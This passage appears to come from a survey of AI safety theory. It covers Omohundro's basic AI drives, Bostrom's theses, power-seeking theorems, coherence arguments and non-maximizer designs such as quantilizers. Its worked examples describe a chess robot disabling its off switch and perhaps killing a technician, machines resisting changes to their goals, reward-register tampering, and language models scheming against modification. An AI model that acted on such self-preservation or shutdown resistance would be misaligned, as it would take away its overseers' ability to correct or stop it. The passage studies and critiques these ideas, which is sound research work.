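Omohundro argued that people and animals are still inconsistent, even though inconsistency harms them, because evolution removes a weakness only when animals keep encountering situations that expose it. He gave the example of a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. Few birds had encountered shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed this weakness. A machine that inspects its own design could find such weaknesses before anyone exploited them, so Omohundro expected the economists' rational agent to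 describe AI much better than it describes people.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on the website LessWrong, examines the assumptions behind this. Omohundro cited people's desire for self-improvement as evidence for the first step, but the critique points out that the many people without this desire should count as evidence against it. It also questions whether an AI would want to turn its goals into a utility function. An agent with messy values might reasonably fear that the conversion would leave out something it cares about. A separate dispute later arose over whether real agents should be expected to become consistent at all. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, traces the argument that advanced AI will behave as a maximizer to Omohundro and to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

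In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, Omohundro (2013) gave a second reason to expect maximizers, which doesn't depend on machines rewriting themselves. He considers the designers of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, though incoming rockets often land in empty fields. If a rocket has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $10,000, and firing $100,000 worth of missiles at it is wasteful. If the chance is 50 per cent, the system should fire. A designer who wants to make such trade-offs consistently has good reason to write down a utility function.

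Exact expected-utility maximization usually takes too much computation. Omohundro estimated that a machine with 10 possible sensations, 10 possible actions and 10 steps to plan would need about 10²¹ operations. He argued that machines using sufficiently powerful approximations would still have the drives. But the drives also require a machine that can affect its own future and whose model of the world includes that ability. An Iron Dome controller that chooses only which rockets to shoot at has no control over its off switch, and neither did Shannon's chess machine.

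### The off switch

Suppose Omohundro's robot values only the number of chess games it wins over the next 100 days, and wins 8 games a day. With probability 0.5, a technician will switch it off for good at the end of the first day. The robot can play as usual or spend the first day disabling the switch. This works with probability 0.9; otherwise, the technician notices and switches the robot off at once.

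| Action | Games won on day 1 | Expected games won on days 2–100 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play as usual | 8 | 0.5 × 792 = 396 | 404 |
| Disable the switch | 0 | 0.9 × 792 ≈ 713 | 713 |

The robot does better by disabling the switch, although its utility function doesn't mention survival. This would hold as long as the attempt had more than a 51 per cent chance of working. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that if the technician keeps trying, the robot has a reason to stop him permanently, since a utility function about chess gives no negative weight to murder.

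The designers could give tampering with the switch a negative weight. If that weight equaled the loss of 400 games, disabling the switch would be worth only 313, and the robot would play as usual. But the designers would have to anticipate everything the robot might do. A penalty for tampering doesn't cover persuading the technician to go home early. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, makes a similar point about forbidding a machine to rewrite itself. If rewriting itself serves its goals, the machine will look for a way around the prohibition, perhaps by building a second machine to do the forbidden work.

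Replacing the robot's unlimited appetite for chess with a thermostat's setpoint doesn't by itself make a planning machine safe to switch off. Suppose the machine's utility is minus the squared distance from 20 degrees, added up over 100 days. The room stays at 20 degrees while the machine runs and falls to 10 when it doesn't, so each day without heating lowers utility by 100. With the same technician, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 99 × (−100) = −4,950. Disabling it loses 100 for the neglected first day and 0.1 × 9,900 = 990 for the risk of failure, which gives an expected utility of −1,090. An actual thermostat makes no forecasts, so it doesn't interfere with its switch.

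A machine doesn't have to maximize to have a reason to avoid being turned off. Without using utility functions, Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it will play none if turned off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this and could explain it to his friends, while at some of his lectures audience members had stood up, red in the face, and screamed. A satisficer that accepts the first plan expected to win 300 games will play as usual and leave the switch alone. If the target is 500 games, playing as usual isn't enough, and the satisficer may well disable the switch.

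### Protecting the utility function

If the robot's owner changed it to divide its time equally between chess and checkers, it would win about 400 games of chess in 100 days instead of 800. Its present utility function assigns no value to checkers, so it has a reason to resist the change. But it should accept the change if the alternative is being unplugged, because 400 wins are better than none. Omohundro expected other systems to make similar bargains. A defeated military system might agree to new goals that kept part of its old ones, and a poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

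He found three further exceptions. First, a utility function can refer to itself, as when a machine's goal is for its own stored utility function to be zero. Second, a very large utility function may take up storage that the machine could use better. Third, as Carl Shulman suggested, a machine can add a desire for revenge to its goals and show the new goals to its rivals, which makes its threats credible even if taking revenge would do it more harm than good.

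Counterfeit utility is Omohundro's version of a problem Klopf had noticed in his neurons. The chess robot presumably has a register that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in the register, it can stop playing and increase the number. If its utility is instead the number of games it actually wins, a false count doesn't increase it, and the robot has a reason to keep the register accurate. Omohundro thought the second definition solved the problem, but it leaves the difficulty Hibbard later raised about machines that learn their own models.

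### Yudkowsky on friendly machines

Yudkowsky had worked on these questions before Omohundro, aiming to build a safe machine. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he distinguished supergoals, which an AI values for their own sake, from subgoals, which it values as means. He argued that people expect a machine to be selfish because evolution made people selfish. An AI whose supergoal was friendliness to humans would value its own survival only as a subgoal, and would sacrifice it if that served people better.

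The drive to preserve goals can therefore help the designers. Yudkowsky later used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want people killed. In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) he answered readers who thought that an AI able to edit its own code would delete any friendliness its makers had put there. He argued that the decision to delete it would have to come from the code the programmers wrote, because the machine contains nothing else that could make decisions. But a machine with the wrong goals has the same reason to keep them, which makes a mistake in the original goals harder to fix.

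Yudkowsky was more wary than Omohundro of generalizing about AI. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), he argued that possible minds differ so much that almost any claim about all of them is likely to be false. He also warned against inferring what a machine will do from what it could do. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but that is no reason to expect a future full of them. Omohundro's argument avoids this mistake because it gives the machine a reason to act. But it assumes the machine has goals of the right kind, and Yudkowsky's warning applies to that assumption too.

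### Bostrom's two theses

In 2002 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that solves a mathematical problem by turning the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. In 2003 he imagined a superintelligence that converts the Earth into facilities for making paperclips. His paper "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) divided the reasoning behind such stories into two claims.

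The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Omohundro had assumed something like this when he imagined a brilliant robot whose only goal was chess. Bostrom defended the thesis partly by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. On that definition, a very intelligent machine could know that people value their lives and use that knowledge only to predict what they will do, much as Good's ethical machine could understand ethics without following it.

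A moral philosopher might object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths, and that anyone who sincerely believes a moral truth must feel some motivation to act on it. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, includes the suggestion that some version of this objection may be correct, but that the stakes are high enough to proceed as if orthogonality were true. That is a sensible precaution, but it isn't evidence for the thesis.

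The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. The list resembles Omohundro's, but Bostrom's argument requires only that agents be good at finding means to their ends, not that they rewrite themselves into consistent maximizers. He also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that doesn't mind its own destruction because it expects others to achieve its goal.

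How far each tendency goes does depend on maximization:

| Tendency | When planning toward a goal is enough | What maximization adds |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shutdown | The goal takes time, and shutdown would prevent it | A reason to reduce even a tiny risk of shutdown, if this is cheap |
| Keeping its goals | The machine judges the change by its present goals | A reason to resist small changes too |
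| Gaining abilities and resources | The machine can't reach its goal with what it has | A reason to continue as long as more would raise expected utility |
| Removing inconsistencies | An inconsistency gets in the way of the goal | A reason to remove every one that costs more than its repair |

A machine that plans might keep itself running and borrow a faster computer. The paperclip story also depends on the third column and a utility function that keeps rising with each paperclip.

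Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tested both theses against several objections. One is that some goals refer to intelligence itself. A machine whose final goal is to be stupid can't remain highly intelligent for long if it is good at achieving its goals. Another is that human motivation is so messy that it is hard to say which of a person's goals are final. Häggström judged the objections far from conclusive but thought they called for caution about the theory's predictions. The first seems to matter little in practice, since hardly anyone would build such a machine. The second is more serious, because a machine that learned from people might have goals as unsettled as theirs.

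### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner and four colleagues used Markov decision processes to make the vague phrase "a wide range of final goals" precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a robot can either switch itself off permanently or go through a door to a hall. From the hall, it can enter room A, B or C and stay there. The robot cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, so only the reward where it ends up matters.

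```
Start ----> Off
  |
  +-------> Hall ----> A
                 ----> B
                 ----> C
```

Four different rewards can be assigned to Off, A, B and C in 24 ways. Off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. An optimal robot therefore stays on in three-quarters of the assignments, whatever the four rewards are.

Turner and his colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the best an agent could achieve from that state, averaged over reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of the three rooms averages 0.75 and Off averages 0.5, so the hall gives the robot more power than Off does.

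The general proof relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes Off the best place to be, swapping the rewards of Off and A produces a function that makes it best to stay on. The same swap works for each room, so with three rooms, every function that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour staying on. The argument works only if the larger set of options contains something like a copy of the smaller one. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent follows an optimal policy.

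The answer depends on how we describe the options. If the robot could choose which of ten shelves to sit on while switched off, and rewards could differ between shelves, shutdown would be best for 10 of every 13 reward assignments. Probably no sensible goal distinguishes between shelves, but ruling out such goals requires knowing which goals are likely, and the counting was supposed to work without that knowledge.

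Turner described a related limit in a 2021 post, "When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives". The tendency disappears if a utility function may assign any value to each complete history of actions and observations, because equal numbers of such functions favour histories that begin with obedience and histories that begin with resistance. Consistency in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense is therefore not enough to produce Omohundro's drives. The utility function must also be about results in the world, as the chess robot's is.

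However, the agent doesn't have to be optimal. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar tendencies appear in any decision procedure that is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its target can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. For example, a satisficer might pick at random among the places whose reward is above some threshold. Across all the ways to assign the rewards, no place has an advantage, so the satisficer ends up in Off a quarter of the time, just as the maximizer does. The result doesn't apply to a program that shuts down whenever someone presses a button, whatever its target.

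None of this shows which reward functions engineers will choose or what a trained machine will pursue. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), Turner himself argued that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce an agent that aims at its reward.

### Gallow and Tarsney

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask the same question in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024). He imagined a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and looked for choices it would be more likely to make than others. He found that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more options later.

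The first bias comes from averaging. Suppose an agent can choose X or Y for certain, or a coin toss between two other outcomes, and the utilities of all four outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The coin toss's expected utility is the average of two draws, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. The coin toss has the highest expected utility of the three options about 30 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for each of the certain outcomes.

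Gallow's second bias matches one item on Bostrom's list, but he found no general bias toward the others, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. The biases can also conflict. For example, a machine that fights its owners may have more choices later if it wins, but fighting leaves a lot to chance.

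Gallow's result assumes random desires, which are a strange model of a machine that engineers have trained for a purpose. A more realistic model could strengthen or weaken the case for expecting takeover. Companies may train machines to accept shutdown, which would weaken it, but they also want machines that finish long tasks, and a machine that is off can't finish anything. Gallow's result is a good objection to the claim that nearly all possible goals lead to takeover, but it is less informative about the goals that companies will try to instil.

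In June 2025 the philosopher Christian Tarsney took up the question in "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?" He assumed that the agents maximize expected utility and left aside whether future machines will do so. He concluded that the claim that power is useful for most goals is partly true but may be of limited use for prediction, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants.

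If a machine could gain control of either a shipyard or a laboratory, which one gave it more power would depend on whether it wanted to move cargo or cure a disease. The ranking is clear only when one option includes everything the other offers. If the machine could achieve from position P whatever it could achieve from position Q, then P is at least as good for every utility function, provided that the machine gives up nothing extra to get there. Near-absolute power comes close to meeting this condition, because an agent that controlled everything could run both the shipyard and the laboratory. Tarsney therefore found instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. For a machine with no such chance, he thought, an observer would often have to know its final goals to predict which kinds of power it would seek.

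## The dispute over coherence arguments, 2015–2026

Gallow and Tarsney assumed an agent that maximizes expected utility and asked what it would do. Whether advanced machines will be maximizers is a separate question. The usual argument that they will be is a coherence argument: an agent that doesn't look like a maximizer accepts losses it could have avoided, and a capable machine would stop accepting them.

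### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay for Arbital, a website that explained ideas from mathematics and AI. He starts from dominated strategies rather than axioms. He calls a strategy dominated if some other strategy would have done strictly better, and argues that anyone who avoids dominated strategies will act as if she had utilities and probabilities.

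One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. For $100,000 he can buy a dialysis machine that will save three people, and for $1 million he can pay for a liver transplant that will save one. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he misses a chance to save two more people and keep $900,000 for other patients. If he never misses such a chance, an observer can find a price, say $500,000 a life, that fits all his decisions, at least when each option is small compared with his budget. Robert need not have a price in mind, and he may think it wicked to put one on a life.

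The same reasoning applies to someone who wants several things. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. No fixed relative value of apples and oranges would justify all three trades, because she bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less.

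Yudkowsky uses bets to make the argument about probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks a match has a 0.6 chance of going ahead, and that the home team has a 0.7 chance of winning if it does. The chance of both should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but she puts it at only 0.2. A bookmaker sells her ten tickets on each of the first two bets and buys ten on the third from her, all at her prices. Each ticket pays $1 if its bet wins, and tickets on the second bet are refunded if the match is cancelled. The bookmaker makes at least $1 whatever happens.

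Yudkowsky concedes that these arguments are not proofs, only intuitive reasons to think a theorem ought to exist. He believes the real argument is the result Wald proved in 1947. He also concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that a machine will look like a maximizer to people who can't see it wasting anything. He recommends expected utility as an interim default because no rival has as many separate arguments supporting it.

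### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour can be described as maximizing a utility function, so the description rules nothing out. Any policy maximizes a reward given for following it, and a utility function can be constructed in the same way. For example, a robot whose motors twitch at random maximizes a utility function that favours exactly those twitches. Nobody can exploit this robot, yet it does not plan to protect its future twitching.

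If outcomes can be whole histories, even the money pump is a weak argument. An agent that pays $3 to trade its way back to the item it started with has a different history from one that kept the item, and it may prefer the history in which it traded. Shah later added that if the machine could predict the world with certainty, the axioms about gambles would be irrelevant. Little would remain beyond the requirement that the machine's ranking of outcomes not go in circles, and he thought it would be strange if the danger of AI followed from that.

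Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied that Shah had refuted a claim Yudkowsky probably never meant to make. On her reading, the argument starts from an agent that already pursues goals and shows that expected utility is the right mathematics for it. She agreed that the theorem doesn't imply that an agent has goals, and that without further constraints the theorem is vacuous even for agents that have them.

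Others have tried to repair the argument by appealing to simplicity. Most policies would need a table of responses larger than the universe, so any machine that someone can build must follow some compact rule, such as pursuing a goal. But a robot that only twitches also follows a compact rule, so simplicity alone doesn't show that a machine will have goals. Customer demand is a separate reason to expect goals, since nobody would pay for a twitching robot. Shah himself thinks people will probably build machines with goals, for reasons of that kind.

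### What training selects for

By 2026, defenders of the argument were relying on training to supply the missing premise. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives two reasons to expect AI agents to be maximizers. Competition may weed out agents with exploitable inconsistencies, and the main technique for training them is reinforcement learning, which is built around an explicit objective.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a parcel and loses 1 for each street it drives along. A direct route of four streets scores 6, and the same route with a three-street loop scores 3. Training reinforces the direct route, so it would remove a preference for histories that contain loops. This is a good answer to the twitching robot example, but it depends on training that grades results, which the theorem doesn't provide. It also covers only inconsistencies that lose the robot points during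 training. If nobody offers the robot a circular series of trades, nothing in training penalizes the preferences that would make it accept one. Like Turner, Levine warns that a trained agent often does not aim at its reward, especially in an environment unlike the one it was trained in.

The evidence on competition is mixed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites economic models in which competitive markets protect people whose preferences violate expected utility, and others in which such preferences survive evolution. A monopolist can profit from a customer who trades in circles, but when several traders compete for her, they bid the profit away.

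### Gaps in preferences

The most technical part of the dispute concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) examined the theorems cited for the coherence argument and found that none states that an agent must look like a maximizer or risk pursuing dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, shows only which preferences a utility function can represent.

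Suppose a program manages a museum's collection for a director who prefers a Roman vase to the same vase with a chip, but can't rank either against a medieval map. She isn't indifferent between the undamaged vase and the map, because if she valued them equally, she would have to prefer the map to the chipped vase.

The museum owns the perfect vase. A dealer offers the map for it, and the program, which has no preference between the two, accepts. He then offers the chipped vase for the map, and the program accepts again. The museum now has a chipped vase when it could have kept the perfect one.

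Thornley's remedy is for the program to remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything it likes less than one of them. The program turned down the perfect vase when it took the map, so it now refuses the chipped vase and keeps the map. The rule never makes the program act against a preference, because it had none between the map and the chipped vase.

Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all the axioms, can object to this rule as he does to resolute plans, because the program's answer to the dealer depends on what the museum used to own. That may be a fair objection to calling the program rational, but the coherence argument is a prediction about what machines will do, and a machine can easily keep a list of what it has given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that many decision theorists don't require preferences to be complete, only that someone could fill the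 gaps in them without contradiction, as the director could by ranking the map above both vases.

Another reply is that the rule gradually completes the program's preferences. After the first trade, the program acts as if it preferred the map to the chipped vase, and an observer could fit a utility function to everything it did. But if the museum had started with the map and traded it for the vase, the program would afterwards have refused a torn map, and the observer would have fitted a different function. Because the function depends on which trades the program has made, the observer can fit it only afterwards and cannot use it to predict those trades.

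Robert's hospital suggests a harder problem. Suppose the program refuses to trade one vase for ten maps in spring, then refuses to trade one map for ten vases in autumn. Both refusals seem permissible if the program can't rank vases against maps, but accepting both offers would have left the museum with nine more of each. To avoid such losses, the program has to compare whole plans. If it always succeeds over many small trades, some exchange rate between maps and vases will roughly fit its decisions. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest here, but it still doesn't determine the rate, which could be anywhere in a wide range.

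*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, an article in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, describes a problem that gambles pose for agents with preference gaps. A dealer tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed crates gets the vase and which the map, then adds a dollar to the left crate. However the coin lands, the program doesn't consider the contents of the right crate worse. The Never Worse Principle forbids ranking an option lower if it never does worse, so the program should not rank the right crate lower, even though both crates are equally likely to hold the vase and only the left one contains a dollar. The article argues that any plausible theory for agents with gaps that obeys this principle will violate transitivity and so expose them to a more serious money pump. A defender of gaps can reject the principle and prefer the crate with the dollar, which seems a small concession.

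One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system whose preferences are incomplete. The request is fair, because Thornley's rule shows that a machine could function with incomplete preferences, but not that useful machines will have them. He has since proposed designing machines with such preferences so that they would neither seek nor resist shutdown.

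### The price of consistency

Adam Bales asked in 2023 whether the wish to avoid exploitation gives an AI enough reason to satisfy the axioms. In his view, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarize it, behaving like a maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. A machine with 1,000 options could compare all 499,500 pairs and remove every cycle from its preferences. Or it could keep its cyclic preferences, lose $3 before a trader sold it back the item it started with, and then refuse to deal with him again.

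Satisfying the axioms can be much harder than that. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara, who showed that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute choices that satisfy the axioms in a practical amount of time. An agent with such a utility function must either violate the axioms to approximate the best choice or obey them and give up on even approximating what it originally wanted. This is a problem for the claim that training for competence selects for coherence, because in these cases the more competent machine may be less coherent. Yudkowsky would reply that people won't notice the remaining inconsistencies. That is plausible for subtle ones, but a machine that takes shortcuts may also make obvious mistakes.

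### People as maximizers, and worlds too large to list

Engineers also use the maximizer as a model of the people whom machines should serve. Programs that learn from human choices commonly assume that a person picks option c with a probability proportional to

exp(β · EU(c))

where β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. If two options have expected utilities of 2 and 1, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 5. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic, whereas this formula treats them as random noise. They also object to the assumption that every person has a single scale of value. In their account people judge options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, and only sometimes manage to weigh these against each other.

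They also do not accept expected utility as a norm for machines. They think it is unnecessary, because of arguments like Thornley's, and insufficient, because it has no bearing on which preferences are acceptable, so a torturer with consistent preferences would satisfy it. Yudkowsky would agree with the second point, since he presents coherence as a constraint on any set of values, not as a source of them.

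*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that machines may also look complete because of how developers collect their training data. Developers usually show people two alternatives and make them pick one, with no option to call them incomparable. If the museum director has to choose between the vase and the map a hundred times and picks each fifty times, a standard model will infer that she values them equally. It will then wrongly predict that she prefers the map to the chipped vase.

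In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé objects that the theory suits only what Savage called small worlds, where an agent can list everything relevant in advance. He repeats Savage's two proverbs to explain the limit. "Look before you leap" is good advice in a small world, but in a large one people must sometimes cross a bridge when they come to it. Naudé concludes that the AI of 2023, such as chatbots and search engines, works in small worlds, so worries about its goals might be somewhat less urgent.

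That reassurance is weaker now. By May 2026, according to Levine, AI systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person some sixteen hours, and they browse the web and run code as they work. But if such systems no longer operate in small worlds, Naudé's premise implies that the theory is a worse guide to them. He also expects error correction to drive machines inevitably toward the rational agent of economics, which is hard to reconcile with this premise. A machine can correct an inconsistency only if it can detect it, and when its list of possible outcomes is incomplete, it may be unable to identify which choice would be consistent.

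### Other forms a mind could take

*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up*, a post that drew replies in early 2025, suggests that the maximizer may be one of several stable patterns for a mind. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.) Language models sometimes behave like the paperclip maximizers in stories, for example by scheming to prevent changes to themselves. The post raises the question of whether any clever mind would come to behave this way, or whether the models are imitating what people have written about AI.

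Its main candidate for another pattern is an economy. Suppose the richest woman in a town wants a library and a slightly poorer man wants a theatre. If floods are impossible, she outbids him and the town builds a library. If a flood is possible, she spends part of her money on defences, and even in a dry year he outbids her and the town builds a theatre. The chance of a flood changes what the town builds in a dry year, which violates independence. Economies become more capable over time despite such violations.

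In a comment, Steven Byrnes answered that, all else being equal, agents who care only about the distant future will affect it more than agents who also care about other things. This is close to true by definition, but the post's author pointed out that such an agent might do best by creating agents unlike itself. For example, an agent that wanted only to map one branch of mathematics might make more progress by creating researchers who loved the whole subject and needed less supervision.

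Levine describes an alternative from neuroscience, active inference, that looks much more like a regulator. Its agent has a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to make its actual observations unsurprising under that distribution. Suppose a creature's distribution gives 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Without a coat, it is equally likely to feel warm or cold, and its average surprise is 1.74 bits. With a coat, it will feel warm with probability 0.95, and the average falls to 0.31 bits, so it puts on the coat.

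So far this is expected utility in another notation, with the logarithm of each probability as the utility. But the agent also gets a bonus for information. A maximizer values information only for the decisions it might improve, while this agent would give something up for information that could not change what it does. By Yudkowsky's standard that is waste, unless we count information among the things the agent wants. However, the bonus saves the agent from planning far ahead to work out what information is worth, which Levine considers an advantage when computing power is limited.

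### Theorems and bets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Shah's construction are both sound, but neither lets us predict how a machine will behave. We can infer more from a recent theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which assumes that the agent is competent. They showed that if an agent stays close to the best possible score while its surroundings change in many ways, we can recover an approximate model of cause and effect from its choices.

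Suppose one drug works only on bacterial infections and another only on viral ones. We tell the agent what share of its patients have bacterial infections and vary that share. If it switches to the antibiotic when the share reaches 40 per cent, it is acting as if 0.4 times the antibiotic's success rate equals 0.6 times the antiviral's, so it must rate the antibiotic one and a half times as effective. A thermostat would fail such a test, because if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. But the theorem assumes the agent's utility function is known, so we can't use it to predict which goals a machine will have or whether they have a limit.

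The rest of the coherence argument depends on three predictions about engineering: that developers will train machines on results, that the machines will come to pursue results outside training, and that further training or competition will remove their remaining inconsistencies faster than new situations expose more. The first already describes much of how companies train agents. The other two could turn out false without contradicting any theorem.

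## Proposals for agents that do not maximize without limit, 2010–2026

If no theorem forces engineers to build maximizers, they could instead build regulators, which keep a quantity at a target, as a thermostat does. A machine with a target it can reach seems to have no reason to seize the world's resources. But a thermostat is harmless partly because it makes no forecasts, which also makes it unable to run a factory. Writers on AI risk were worried about machines that plan, and they doubted that such a machine would stop once it reached its target.

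### Exactly one million paperclips

Nick Bostrom considered an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips, rather than as many as possible. Suppose its utility is 1 if there are exactly a million and 0 otherwise, so it maximizes the probability that the number is right. After making and counting the clips, it is 99 per cent sure that it has made a million. Suppose each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

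| Recounts | Probability of exactly a million | Gain from the last recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

The goal has a maximum, but the machine can never assign probability 1 to having reached it. Another recount therefore always raises expected utility, as does a bigger computer to check whether the counting equipment is faulty. A thermostat avoids this problem because it cannot represent the possibility that its reading is wrong.

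The designers could penalize the machine for its effort. If the penalty for each recount is 0.0001, a third recount isn't worthwhile and the machine stops after two. But the penalty covers only the kinds of effort the designers thought to list. If they penalize use of the factory's electricity, the machine can still recount on a neighbour's computers without penalty. The designers could also count any total from 990,000 to 1,010,000 as success. This makes success nearly certain after one count, but still leaves a small doubt for the machine to reduce. All these repairs change what the machine maximizes without stopping it from maximizing.

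### Satisficers that build maximizers

Simon's satisficer drops the search for the best option altogether. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that this might not help either. The satisficer in Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) values every paperclip equally and is content once the expected number reaches 9, for example when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. It doesn't need to keep counting. But it may reach its target by any method that works, and one method is to turn itself into a maximizer. Armstrong's reason is the inequality

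E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

A satisficer that turns itself into a maximizer can't lower its expected utility unless others punish maximizers, because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. For a machine that can edit its own code, removing the rule that lets it accept a good enough outcome might be simpler than planning a paperclip business.

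Readers objected that a satisficer with an acceptable plan has no reason to become a maximizer. Armstrong answered that it has no reason not to, since becoming a maximizer is acceptable too. One reader then supplied a case where it does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer, needs an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. She would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for the 10 and so expect 9, which means Sally can reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximizer. If she could commit to a whole plan before the toss, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but she would then make the same choices as a maximizer.

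An agent's behavior depends on what "good enough" applies to. A satisficer whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips will accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An agent whose utility stops increasing after the ninth paperclip would reject the gamble because its expected utility is almost zero. But this agent still maximizes a bounded utility function, so it may keep recounting its paperclips to become more certain that it has nine.

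*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a later design, in which the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. If one plan yields 6 paperclips on average and another yields 16, the agent can reach an average of 9 by choosing the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. This agent does not maximize, and it has a reason not to build a maximizer, which would overshoot the target. But fixing the average still allows extreme outcomes. A plan that yields a million paperclips with a probability of nine in a million, and otherwise none, also averages 9, so the designers need further rules to exclude such plans.

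### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, proposed a different way to avoid extreme plans. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, such as the plans human traders ordinarily choose, weighted by how often they choose them. It ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

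Suppose human traders use 10,000 plans equally often, and the most profitable one would crash the market. A machine that imitated the traders would pick that plan once in 10,000 times, and a maximizer would pick it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose at random from the 1,000 most profitable plans, so it would pick that plan once in 1,000 times.

The general bound follows from the definition. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of plan a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. For plans in the top fraction, Q(a) is D(a)/q, and for all others it is zero, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm a plan does, and harm is never negative, then

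Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. If a crash does $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 million from the imitator, $10 million from the quantilizer and $10 billion from the maximizer. The bound holds even if the designers don't know which plans are harmful. It also covers plans to build a maximizer, as long as people who trade shares seldom build one.

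*When to use quantilization* describes the original setting as one where anything left out of the written utility function can only make a plan worse. It credits Vanessa Kosoy with the argument that quantilizing gives the best guaranteed minimum in that setting. Intuitively, people may forget to include some possible failures in a reward, but they are less likely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves.

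The quantilizer still ranks plans by expected utility, but because it does not maximize, it can do less. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, q must be close to one in a million before the quantilizer is likely to find the cure, and the bound then allows about a million times the ordinary harm. In the trading example, a quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 picks the plan that causes the crash.

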